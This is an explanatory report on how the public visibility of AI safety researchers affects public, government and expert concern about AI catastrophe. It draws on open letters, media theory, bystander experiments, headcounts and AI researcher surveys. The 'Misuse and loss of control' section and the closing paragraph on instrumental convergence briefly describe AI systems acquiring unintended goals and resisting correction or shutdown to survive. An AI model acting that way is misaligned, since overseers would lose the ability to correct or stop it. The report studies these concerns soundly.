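# How the visibility of AI safety researchers affects public and government concern about AI risk

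## Background: the risk, the researchers and how the warnings became public

AI catastrophic risk is the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) causes mass death or a lasting loss of human control, either because people misuse it or because the systems act on their own. Existential risk is the part of it that would end humanity or permanently ruin its future. If someone used an AI model to help design a pandemic that killed a hundred million people, that would be a catastrophe, but humanity would survive it. Some researchers work mainly on preventing such harm. Since 2014 a few of them, along with far more famous scientists and entrepreneurs, have warned about the risk in newspapers, open letters and speeches. It is still unclear how much those warnings have influenced the public and governments.

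### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm. For instance, a group that lacks the training to make a dangerous pathogen might get the missing steps from a capable model. In his Nobel *Banquet speech*, Geoffrey Hinton (2024) gave two examples of near-term danger: new viruses, and weapons that decide by themselves whom to kill. Hinton is a computer scientist whose work on neural networks underlies most current AI.

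Loss of control does not require malice. Developers train a system to pursue goals, the goals it acquires differ from the ones they intended, and the system becomes capable enough to resist when people try to correct it or switch it off. It has a reason to resist being switched off whatever its goals are, because it can't achieve them while it is off. In the same speech, Hinton called this a longer-term existential threat and said that nobody knows whether people can stay in control of machines more intelligent than themselves. Ten years earlier, Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) had drawn the same distinction in *Stephen Hawking*, an article that The Independent headed with the name of its most famous author. They wrote that the short-term impact of AI depends on who controls it, and the long-term impact on "whether it can be controlled at all."

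Misuse and loss of control can overlap, as with Hinton's self-directing weapons, but the distinction matters when reading a poll because a person who says AI is dangerous may be thinking of terrorists, runaway machines, or neither. The remedies also differ, since keeping a model away from criminals helps against misuse but does little against a system that its own developer cannot control. Loss of control is the more disputed risk because it depends on a forecast about machines that nobody had built when the warnings began.

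### Who the researchers are

In this report, an AI safety researcher is someone whose main work is preventing severe harm from advanced AI. The boundary is disputed. For example, training a commercial chatbot to refuse questions about explosives could be considered safety work or ordinary product work, so anyone counting the field's researchers has to state whom they include.

These researchers work at AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, at universities, at non-profits devoted largely to AI safety and, most recently, at government institutes such as Britain's AI Security Institute. One of the non-profits, the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, does research, trains newcomers and campaigns on the issue. The field was much smaller in 2014, when Hawking and his co-authors complained that little serious research was going on outside four non-profit institutes: the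 Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and the Future of Life Institute.

Most of the famous people who warned about AI do not meet the definition of an AI safety researcher. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) distinguished "AI scientists" from "AI safety researchers", and named only three people in the second group, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Stephen Hawking was a physicist, Elon Musk runs companies, and Hinton spent his career making neural networks work better. Visibility here means how much of the research, the researchers and their warnings reaches people outside the field. It can therefore rise a great deal while the people who do the research stay almost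 unknown. Even if a warning from Hawking changes opinion, a larger or better-funded group of safety researchers would not necessarily do the same.

### Four ways of taking a risk seriously

Reports about public opinion often conflate four things: believing that a catastrophe is likely, worrying about it, ranking it high against other issues when voting or setting priorities (which political scientists call salience), and supporting a policy, such as a licence for powerful models or a ban on them. Here, "concern" means how worried people tell pollsters they are.

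A nurse might think it more likely than not that AI will end in disaster within her children's lifetime, yet name hospital waiting lists and rent when asked what will decide her vote. She may feel that her government has no power over companies in California, think the disaster will come whatever anyone does, or have more urgent problems. A poll that measured only how likely she thinks the disaster is, or only how high a priority she gives it, would misrepresent her views.

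Measures of concern also give different results in real data. YouGov (2023) asked people in Britain to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 17% included robots or AI. Only about one in ten expected an extinction event in their lifetime, yet 64% wanted the government to prepare contingency plans for threats from robots and AI. None of these three questions measures how worried people are. The first asked which causes would be most likely if extinction happened, so people who thought extinction unlikely could still choose AI. Almost as many people (62%) wanted contingency plans for meteorites as for AI, which suggests that people readily support such plans when they aren't asked to give anything up for them.

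### The warnings, 2014 to 2025

Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek published their article on 1 May 2014, while *Transcendence*, a film about a scientist who merges with a machine, was in cinemas. Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, was the only AI specialist among them; the other three were physicists. They argued that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might be the last. They pointed out that no physical law prevents a machine from computing better than a brain does, and that a machine of superhuman intelligence could improve its own design.

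That summer Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a long philosophical book about the same possibility. He argued that a machine far more intelligent than people could be extremely hard to control, and that its makers would need to solve that problem before they built it. Brundage (2015) reviewed the book for the journal *Futures* in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, but its best-known reader was Musk. He recommended it on Twitter on 2 August and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes", according to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014). On 24 October, he told an audience member at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat and that he was increasingly inclined to favour national and international oversight. His phrase "summoning the demon", from the same answer, spread more widely, and Kedmey (2014) led with it in *Elon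 Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*. Musk had also invested in the technology. He, Mark Zuckerberg and Ashton Kutcher had put $40 million into a company that wanted to build an artificial brain, and Musk said he did so partly to keep an eye on what was going on.

Hawking gave his most quoted warning when the BBC asked him about an upgrade to the system he used to speak. He replied that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race." The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* contrasted his view with that of Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who expected people to remain in charge of the technology for a fairly long time. AFP (2014) distributed the story worldwide the next day, 3 December, with a comparison to the *Terminator* films.

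In the first days of January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico, and by 11 January more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed the institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The letter was milder than the warnings from Musk and Hawking. It called for more research on making AI systems robust and beneficial, mentioned only "potential pitfalls" and did not use the word "extinction". Its mildness probably helped to attract prominent signatories, including Hinton, Yoshua Bengio (another founder of modern neural networks), the three founders of DeepMind, and Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory and later became a prominent critic of extinction warnings. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots noted that Musk gave $10 million on 15 January for research grants in the spirit of the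 letter.

The next burst of warnings came eight years later, after ChatGPT had made a capable language model available to the public. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, demanded that all AI laboratories stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories would not do so quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Their stated reasons included propaganda, job losses and nonhuman minds that might replace humanity, so it is impossible to tell from a signature which of these the signatory feared. Hendrix (2023) listed Bengio, Russell, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak among the signatories, and noted that Musk funded and advised the institute. Kahn (2023) reported more than 1,100 names by 29 March. The total later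 passed 31,000, but anyone could add a name, so it does not measure expert opinion.

Hinton did not sign. On 1 May, *The New York Times* published an interview in which he explained that he had left Google after ten years to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Fortune (2023) quoted him expressing regret over his life's work and saying it was hard to see how to stop "bad actors" from using AI for bad things. That remark was about misuse, but interviewers soon pressed him on extinction as well. AFP (2024) described him as a big name within AI who was largely unknown outside it until that spring, when his face suddenly appeared on television screens across the world.

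The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the shortest of the warnings, followed four weeks later. Its single 22-word sentence places reducing the risk of extinction from AI among the world's priorities, "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war." It contains no probability, no account of how extinction would happen and no policy. In the terms set out above, it makes a claim about ranking, whereas the pause letter demanded a policy. People who agreed on very little else could sign it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), dated 30 May, lists among the signatories Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the chief executives of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bill Gates and the American congressman Ted Lieu also signed. Leaders of Meta, Facebook's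 parent company, did not.

In the preamble, the organisers wrote that people find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the statement was meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts share that concern. A fact is common knowledge when people know it and also know that the others know it. The statement would therefore show an expert who had kept quiet for fear of looking eccentric that respected colleagues had already spoken.

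In October 2024 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gave Hinton the Nobel Prize in Physics, jointly with John Hopfield of Princeton. The prize was for their work on neural networks, not his warnings, but it gave him a larger audience for them. Besides giving the banquet speech, he told the Nobel organisation, in *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, that leading researchers nearly all agree that machines will become more intelligent than people but disagree about when. Not every expert would accept that claim.

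Two further warnings came in the autumn of 2025. In September Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who had both signed the mild letter of 2015, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and they want governments to stop its development by international agreement. On 22 October the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the version of the announcement now on the institute's website, defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until the work has strong public support and there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. Russell, who signed the statement,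 denied that this was a ban "in the usual sense" and called it a demand for adequate safety measures.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* had more than 700 signatories on the first day, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). Hinton and Bengio signed again, joined by Prince Harry, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, evangelical leaders, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed, according to the institute's newsletter. The statement's declared purpose, worded almost as it was in 2023, was to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures object. More warnings followed in the summer and September of 2026.

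Before leaving for Stockholm, Hinton said of his warnings that the prize would "make people take me more seriously", as reported in the University of Toronto's *As his public stature grows, ‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton heads to Stockholm*. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister whose government held the first international AI safety summit in 2023, had hoped that visible government attention would calm people. Days after the extinction statement, he said he wanted them "to be reassured that the government is looking very carefully at this", a remark YouGov quoted beside its survey. Does seeing these people and their work change what others believe, and if so, does it make them more worried or less?

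## Why visible researchers might raise concern, or lower it

### News coverage and the public's priorities

Few people will meet an AI safety researcher, so most of what the public knows about the field comes from the news. McCombs and Shaw, in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), tested how much news coverage shapes which issues people think matter. During the 1968 American presidential campaign, they interviewed 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not firmly decided how to vote, and asked them what the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. Over roughly the same weeks, they sorted the political coverage in nine newspapers, magazines and television news programmes by topic and prominence.

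The correlation between how prominently the news covered an issue and how important voters judged it to be was +0.967, where +1 is a perfect match. Among voters who leaned towards a candidate, priorities were closer to the news as a whole than to the news about their own side in 18 of 24 comparisons, which makes it less likely that they were picking out the stories that suited them. McCombs and Shaw took the idea from the political scientist Bernard Cohen, who had written that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about."

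They admitted that a correlation doesn't prove the effect. Editors might follow their readers, though that seems unlikely here because none of the nine outlets was based in Chapel Hill. Voters and editors might also have been reacting to the same events, since the Vietnam War would have worried people however the papers covered it. Later studies have mostly found weaker links in the same direction. According to McCombs, the vast majority of comparisons give correlations of +0.50 or higher, and over the 1960s coverage in news magazines correlated at +0.78 with answers to Gallup's question about the most important problem facing the country. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) called the evidence mixed but positive overall, and often causal, especially for issues that don't directly affect most people, such as foreign policy.

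An AI catastrophe is an issue of that kind, because nobody has lived through one. If agenda-setting works here, more people should name AI among the country's main problems after a burst of warnings like that of spring 2023, even if their estimate of the chance of catastrophe hardly changes. If coverage multiplied and AI ranked no higher in people's priorities, the theory would have failed for this issue. A rise would be harder to interpret, because much AI news is about jobs, share prices or cheating at school, and a person who calls AI a top problem may never have heard of a safety researcher.

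### How a warning gains or loses force on the way

Agenda-setting concerns the amount of coverage, while a second theory concerns what happens to a warning as it passes from one person or organisation to the next. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) tried to explain why risks that experts consider minor sometimes cause great public alarm and large economic losses. They argued that a hazard interacts with psychological, social, institutional and cultural processes that can strengthen or weaken the public's response. The people and organisations that pass on signals about a risk act as "amplification stations", which include the scientist who communicates the risk assessment, the news media, cultural groups and people's personal networks. The amplified risk changes how people behave, which then has further effects.

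Suppose a safety researcher finds that a new model can help with one step in making a pathogen. She writes a cautious paper, a newspaper reports it without the caveats, and a senator who reads the story calls a hearing, which leads to another week of stories. Concern grows even though the model is no more dangerous than before. The same finding could get little attention if the company described it as a routine test result and no editor thought it worth printing. On this theory, a more prominent researcher has a stronger effect on public concern, and so does an official body that repeats her finding.

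There is some evidence for this process. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe an experiment by Moussaïd and colleagues, who had people pass a message about a controversial topic along a chain and found that the risk sounded greater as the message was retold. *Social amplification of risk*, an early analysis of 128 hazard events, attributed much of their social and economic impact to such processes, but the amplification appeared to depend on the characteristics of the risk as well as on publicity. Those events had all happened, whereas for AI catastrophe there are only forecasts, test results and smaller incidents to amplify. It isn't obvious that these are amplified in the same way as an event like a chemical spill.

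The theory's main weakness is that it allows for both amplification and damping, so almost any outcome can be made to fit it afterwards. Testing it requires predicting in advance whether each station will amplify or dampen concern. For example, if a government body repeats one scientist's warning and ignores another with the same content from an equally well-known scientist, concern should rise more after the first. If it rises equally after both, the government body's repetition did not amplify concern.

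### Smoke in a waiting room

People also judge danger by watching how others react, which psychologists call social proof. In 1968 Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in questionnaires, then let smoke into the room through a wall vent. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. Others sat with two actors who, according to Macmillan's psychology textbook, looked up briefly and went back to their questionnaires, and only 10% of those students reported it. When three real participants sat together, nobody did anything in five of the eight groups, even when the smoke made them cough.

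If each of three people had a 75% chance of reporting the smoke, uninfluenced by the other two, at least one of them would report it in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). In fact, someone reported it in only three of the eight groups (38%). Eight groups is a small sample, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap that wide.

Other people's presence does not always have this effect. The podcast Skeptoid describes a study of video footage from three places, which found that bystanders intervened in about 90% of public conflicts and were most likely to do so when the most people were around. A street fight is unmistakable, but people probably copy each other's calm when they aren't sure that anything is wrong, such as when smoke from a vent might be steam. Few risks leave as much room for doubt as AI.

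Eliezer Yudkowsky made the connection to AI in 2017, in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a machine that can do roughly any intellectual work that people can.) He argued that a fire alarm works by creating common knowledge. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else does, so people can walk out without looking foolish. They leave even though an alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door. Yudkowsky could not recall a single alarm in his life that had coincided with an actual fire. The organisers of the 2023 extinction statement said they wanted to create common knowledge among experts.

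He argued that no advance in AI will ever do this. Even the people closest to an invention can misjudge it. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and flew two years later. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and ran one in 1942. Signs of progress are also ambiguous. When the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, people could conclude either that machines had become cleverer or that chess needed less cleverness than they had thought. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists other feats that people had proposed as signs that AGI was close, including winning at Go, passing a Turing test and driving a car. Machines have done these things, but people never widely agreed that any of them was the sign.

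Yudkowsky doubted that the experts who seemed calm had good reasons to be. At a conference where well-known AI researchers were agreeing that AGI was very far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. He thought they were like the students in the smoke experiment, each looking calm partly because the others did.

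If this is right, a researcher who warns in public is like the student who gets up to report the smoke. She may not add any new facts about AI, but she makes it easier for people who were privately worried to say so. Social proof therefore leads to a distinct prediction, which an experiment could test by giving everyone the same information about AI, telling half of them that many experts are worried, and asking everyone to sign a public petition. More people should sign in the group told about the experts, and the difference should be greatest among those who were already privately worried. If the two groups sign at the same rate, embarrassment was not what held people back.

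Social proof can also reduce concern, as it did when the students sat with actors. Someone who reads about a handful of alarmed researchers may also know that many engineers are building AI and seem untroubled. The researchers' alarm then has to outweigh the visible calm of the rest of the industry.

Katja Grace studies the future of AI at the research group AI Impacts. In *Beyond fire alarms* (Grace, 2021), she tentatively accepted that shame about looking frightened makes people less cautious, but she doubted that alarms cure it. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, participants who sat with actors stayed in the room even though a fire alarm was also ringing. In another film, people waited for someone to tell them what to do and responded readily when a person in a vest said they should go. Grace thinks people usually escape danger more gradually. One person asks whether anyone else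 can smell something, another thinks it might be smoke, and a third gets up to look. She cites the hole in the ozone layer and the early experiments with recombinant DNA as cases where a few people worried first and others followed without any single alarm.

She also suggested that an alarm helps because it spares people from relying on their own judgement. In her view, it is less embarrassing to report that the median AI researcher gives a 5% chance of disaster than to say that AI seems scary. She wrote that the news that Stephen Hawking considered AI a problem was arguably more like a fire alarm than DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo was, because someone else had taken responsibility for judging the danger. A university or government could go further and order people to act, although she saw no reason to expect its alarm to be better calibrated than anyone else's judgement.

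Yudkowsky could accept most of this and still say that a slow build-up of concern is not reassuring if there is little time. But the two accounts imply different effects from famous signatories. If a warning works by creating common knowledge, as in Yudkowsky's account, willingness to speak should jump soon after a statement that everyone hears about. Grace's account implies a slower rise, as each person who speaks makes it a little easier for the next. The online essay *AI fire alarm scenarios* offers a rough threshold for an alarm: an event that makes 90% of AI researchers sound more worried than Brian Christian, who wrote a popular book on the difficulty of aligning AI with human values.

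### Reassurance

Visible researchers might also make people less worried by showing them that someone is already working on the problem. For example, someone who reads that AI companies employ safety teams and that the government has opened an institute might conclude that qualified people have the problem under control, and stop thinking about it. This fall in concern is the reassurance effect, and Rishi Sunak was relying on it in 2023.

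Another of Darley and Latané's experiments suggests how it might work. Participants heard a fellow student who seemed to be having a seizure. Every participant who believed nobody else was listening tried to help, and 85% did so before the seizure ended, according to Macmillan's textbook. Of those who believed four other people were listening, only 31% tried to help in that time. They could not see the others, so they could not have copied their calm. They more likely expected one of the others to help.

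If safety research makes catastrophe less likely, people who learn about it are right to feel somewhat reassured. This becomes a problem when the research reassures people no matter how little it has achieved, or when they stop supporting other precautions such as regulation.

The opposite reaction is just as easy to imagine. Someone who had never thought about AI catastrophe might learn that companies pay people to prevent one, and decide that the danger must be real. Climate researchers have tested for a similar pair of reactions to solar geoengineering, a proposal to cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. Critics feared moral hazard, meaning that people who heard about the research would see less need to cut emissions. Others thought the news might be a "clarion call", because people would infer that the climate must be in a bad way if scientists were considering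 spraying sulphur dioxide into the upper atmosphere.

Fairbrother's *Geoengineering, moral hazard, and trust in climate science* (2016) found that a short introduction to geoengineering made no difference to most British people's willingness to pay taxes on polluting energy. *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support*, by Antoan, Chiang and colleagues (2025), reports a larger test on 2,509 Americans. Participants were randomly assigned to read about geoengineering, cutting emissions, both or neither, and were then asked how far they supported eight climate policies, including a carbon tax. About 70% of those who read about geoengineering knew that some experts consider releasing sulphur dioxide promising, against about 20% of the others. Yet their support for cutting emissions did not change significantly, and the small differences were towards more support.

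Antoan and colleagues also measured worry, which is closer to the question about AI. People who read only about geoengineering became more worried about global warming than people who read neither text. Those who read both did not become significantly more worried. Reading about geoengineering also made people slightly less confident, by 0.14 standard deviations, that technology could solve the problem without large cuts in emissions, which is the opposite of what the moral hazard argument would suggest.

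People can say they support something without giving anything up, so two studies measured behaviour. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024) ran an experiment with real money at stake on 2,284 Americans and found no significant effect, according to Antoan and colleagues. Merk and Wagner (2024), in *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation*, tested messages on about 340,000 people on Facebook. Mentioning geoengineering did not change how likely people were to support an environmental charity, except when the messengers and the wording were extreme.

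Exceptions in both directions suggest that how the research is described matters more than the fact that it is being done. Antoan and colleagues cite an experiment by Raimi and colleagues in which a highly optimistic account of geoengineering, suggesting that little else would be needed, reduced support for cutting emissions, while a more moderate account did not. They also cite a German study in which information about geoengineering made people willing to pay more to offset their emissions. If AI is similar, a company that says its safety team has the problem under control might reassure people, while a researcher who admits that nobody knows how to control a superhuman machine is unlikely to.

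The comparison has a serious flaw, though. Geoengineering sounds dangerous in itself, and the thought of acid in the sky may have caused some of the extra worry. AI safety research does not sound dangerous, so reading about it may not alarm people in the same way. Geoengineering is also a possible substitute for cutting emissions, while safety research is one of the main remedies for AI risk. People might reasonably feel calmer about a problem when they see work on its remedy.

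The closest experiments on AI don't settle whether visible researchers raise or lower concern. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which AI experts read articles about AI safety, including an excerpt by Stuart Russell. Afterwards they were slightly less likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated and slightly more likely to say that researchers should be concerned, but the changes were too small to rule out chance. These experts were also reading arguments for concern, which is different from learning that other people are working on the problem. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) varied whether a company had safeguards to reduce the chance that its AI model suffered, then asked people how strongly they supported the project. That question concerned a machine's welfare, so the answers are weak evidence about fear of catastrophe.

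No published experiment seems to test the reassurance effect directly for AI safety research, though one may exist. Such an experiment would be cheap to run. One group would read an accurate account of who works on AI safety and how the work is funded, another would read something unrelated, and both would say how worried they were and which precautions they supported. If the first group was less worried, that would be evidence of reassurance. If the groups did not differ, the account might still have reassured some readers and alarmed others, so the experimenters would also need to ask participants how serious they think experts consider the risk to be and how well they think experts are handling it.

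### What a headcount says about the risk

People may also draw conclusions from the size of the field. A sceptic might say that if AI really threatened everyone, more scientists would be working on it. The strength of that argument depends on two probabilities. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief given new evidence, shows how to combine them.

Say the sceptic starts with a 10% belief that the risk is serious. She thinks that a serious risk would have only a small field of researchers 30% of the time, and that a risk that isn't serious would have one 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 risks that look like this one, 100 are serious and 900 are not. Of the serious ones 30 have a small field, and of the others 810 do. So when she learns that the field is small, her belief should fall to 30 out of 840, or 3.6%:

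(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.036

Now suppose that serious risks are often neglected, so that 80% of them have a small field too. Then 80 of the 890 risks with small fields are serious, and her belief falls only from 10% to 9%. The number of researchers is the same in both cases, but small fields are three times as common among harmless risks as among serious ones in the first case, and only slightly more common in the second.

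The choice between 30% and 80% depends on whether serious risks attract scientists and funding. A catastrophe that has never happened may not, because there are no victims to demand research, the benefit of prevention is spread over everybody, and a talented programmer can usually earn more by making AI more capable. A small field would be much better evidence that the risk is minor if many competent people had studied the problem closely, with money available, and then moved on. A fair estimate would need a list of risks drawn up before anyone knew how they turned out, since the famous cases of neglect are famous because the danger was real.

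AI researchers don't appear to think the size of the AI safety field reflects a considered judgment about the risk. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 70% of respondents thought society should prioritise AI safety research more than it did. The survey defined safety research broadly enough to include policy work on maximising the public benefits of AI, so their support was not quite an endorsement of the warnings. About 55% also thought people's concerns about future risks were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research.

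The same arithmetic applies when a field grows. Under the sceptic's first set of assumptions, a large field is 70% likely if the risk is serious and 10% likely if it isn't, so learning that many people work on AI safety should raise her belief that the risk is serious from 10% to 44%. If she thinks serious risks are usually neglected, and so lowers the 70% to 20%, her belief rises only to 18%. A few rich donors or a fashion among graduates could also produce a large field whether or not the danger was real. If she allows for this by keeping the 70% but raising the 10% to 40%, her belief reaches only 16%. All of these calculations start from the number of researchers she believes there are, which may be far from the true number.

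## How many safety researchers there are and how well known they are

### The published counts

Published estimates of the number of people working on AI safety range from about 400 to a few thousand. The field grew between the earliest estimate and the latest, but the estimates also differ on who belongs in the field.

80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on careers that do good, estimated in January 2023 that around 400 people in the world were working directly on reducing the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI. About three quarters of them did technical research, and the rest worked on strategy, governance or advocacy. *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people* gives a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000. The charity also estimated that roughly 800 more people worked in complementary roles, such as managing operations, which would bring the total to about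 1,200.

Stephen McAleese also estimated in a 2022 blog post that 400 people worked on AI safety, and people kept citing the figure. The online thread *what happened to the only 400 people work in ai safety* includes his updated count, which by 2025 was 600 people in technical research and 500 in other work such as policy and campaigning. These are full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their time on safety count as one.

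McAleese searched for organisations that work on AI safety, partly with an AI research tool, and estimated the number of staff at each from its website. People at some of them soon corrected him. He counted 10 technical staff at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, but a researcher there thought there were about 18. He counted 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but a member guessed that perhaps a quarter of them did relevant work. Apart Research is on the list twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. Errors like these partly cancel out. The Berkeley researcher was more worried about omissions, including many Chinese groups and academics who work on safety without calling it that. McAleese suspected that the field had grown faster in universities than in new organisations.

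Company staff are just as hard to count. McAleese's list has 40 people at Anthropic, 40 at Google DeepMind, 25 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta, or 110 in all. A company with a looser definition of safety work could report a much higher figure. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated that the people at the companies who focus on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. That would be a few hundred at most, even though her idea of safety included AI's errors and its effects on users' mental health, which 80,000 Hours would not have counted.

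80,000 Hours has since raised its own estimate from 400 to "a few thousand people" focusing on the most important risks from AGI. The new estimate probably includes more kinds of work than the old one, so the increase is a poor measure of growth. The total may soon rise again, because an estimated 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026. That is about twice McAleese's count of the whole field, though many of these fellows may not find jobs in it.

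### What people conclude from the number

Recruiters use the small number of safety researchers as a reason to join. Sulzhenko, in *What do I mean by AI Safety?*, quotes the newer 80,000 Hours estimate under the heading that work on these problems is "tractable but neglected". For comparison, 80,000 Hours notes that a single conservation group, the Nature Conservancy, has 3,000 to 4,000 employees. Sulzhenko adds that there are 400 open jobs and that funders hope to give away tens of billions of dollars. The argument that one more person makes a bigger difference in a small field is reasonable if the risk is real, but it was stronger when the estimate was 400 people.

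Olson used a similar number to criticise the companies. She described their spending on safety jobs as a rounding error compared with what they spend on making their systems more powerful, and thought readers should be alarmed. Neither she nor Sulzhenko treated the size of the field as evidence about how great the danger is.

Sceptics have used an apparent lack of concern among people who work in AI as a reason to doubt the danger. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its surveys, Katja Grace writes that people have often assumed or stated that nobody who works in AI is worried about existential risk. She accepts that this would be a strong reason for the public to feel reassured if it were true. But counting safety researchers can't show whether it is true, because people can worry about a risk without working on it. McAleese counted 1,100 people, far fewer than the roughly 20,000 authors AI Impacts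 found at six leading AI publication venues, and someone who looked only at the headcount might assume that the rest were unconcerned.

### What other AI researchers believe

AI Impacts has surveyed them four times. In October 2023 it wrote to those 20,000 authors for its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, and 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the results. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Two other versions of the question had medians of 5% or 10%.

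The newest edition of the AI Impacts survey came out in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts invited 19,874 people and 2,052 (10%) replied. After removing those it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 responses. The median estimate had doubled to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of such an outcome, and 26% gave at least 25%.

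The doubling overstates the change in opinion. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a modest share of respondents move up a step, and one wording of the question had already produced a median of 10% in 2023. The response rate also fell by a third between the two surveys, which may have changed the mix of respondents. The events of 2026 didn't cause the rise, because they came more than a year after respondents filled in the survey. The typical researcher's view also changed little after the warnings of spring 2023. Five months after the extinction statement, the median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome was the same as in 2016.

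Researchers disagreed about what to do despite the estimated 10% chance of catastrophe. When asked which pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster, 29% the current pace and 34% slower. While 83% thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, only 46% thought the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio mentions another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in an open-ended question. This is probably the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, which Grace criticises for a response rate of 4%. The two results are compatible, since a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still spend more time worrying about deepfakes.

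Small changes in wording can have large effects on survey answers. In the 2024 survey, the median researcher expected an even chance by 2042 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was when every occupation could be automated, the date was 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys. A quarter of respondents put the risk at 1% or less and another quarter put it at 25% or more, which the political commentator Richard Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, took as evidence of a field that "can’t agree on anything." The answers do show that there is no consensus on the number, but an outsider who had heard that the experts all dismiss the risk would still learn something from a median of 10%.

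The usual objection to these surveys is that respondents select themselves. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complained that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If other sceptics did the same, the remaining respondents would be more worried than the field as a whole.

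Grace replies that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and that AI Impacts paid people to take part, which should attract some who don't care about the subject. She adds that about 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey. She also found that the median among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of machines smarter than humans was 5%, the same as everyone else's.

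That last check is good evidence that safety enthusiasts did not produce the result. It can't correct for the absence of people like Dietterich, though, and someone who has barely thought about a question may write down 5% without meaning much by it. If researchers who would give at least a 10% chance of extinction or permanent loss of power were twice as likely as others to reply in 2024, about 34% of the people invited would hold that view, compared with 51% of the sample. Self-selection on that scale would turn a slight majority into a large minority.

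In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field examined whether researchers who doubt the danger of AI know the arguments for it. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at the AI conference NeurIPS, and 111 replied. A third of those who replied had never heard of, or knew only by name, the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests. Only 21% had a fair knowledge of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival.

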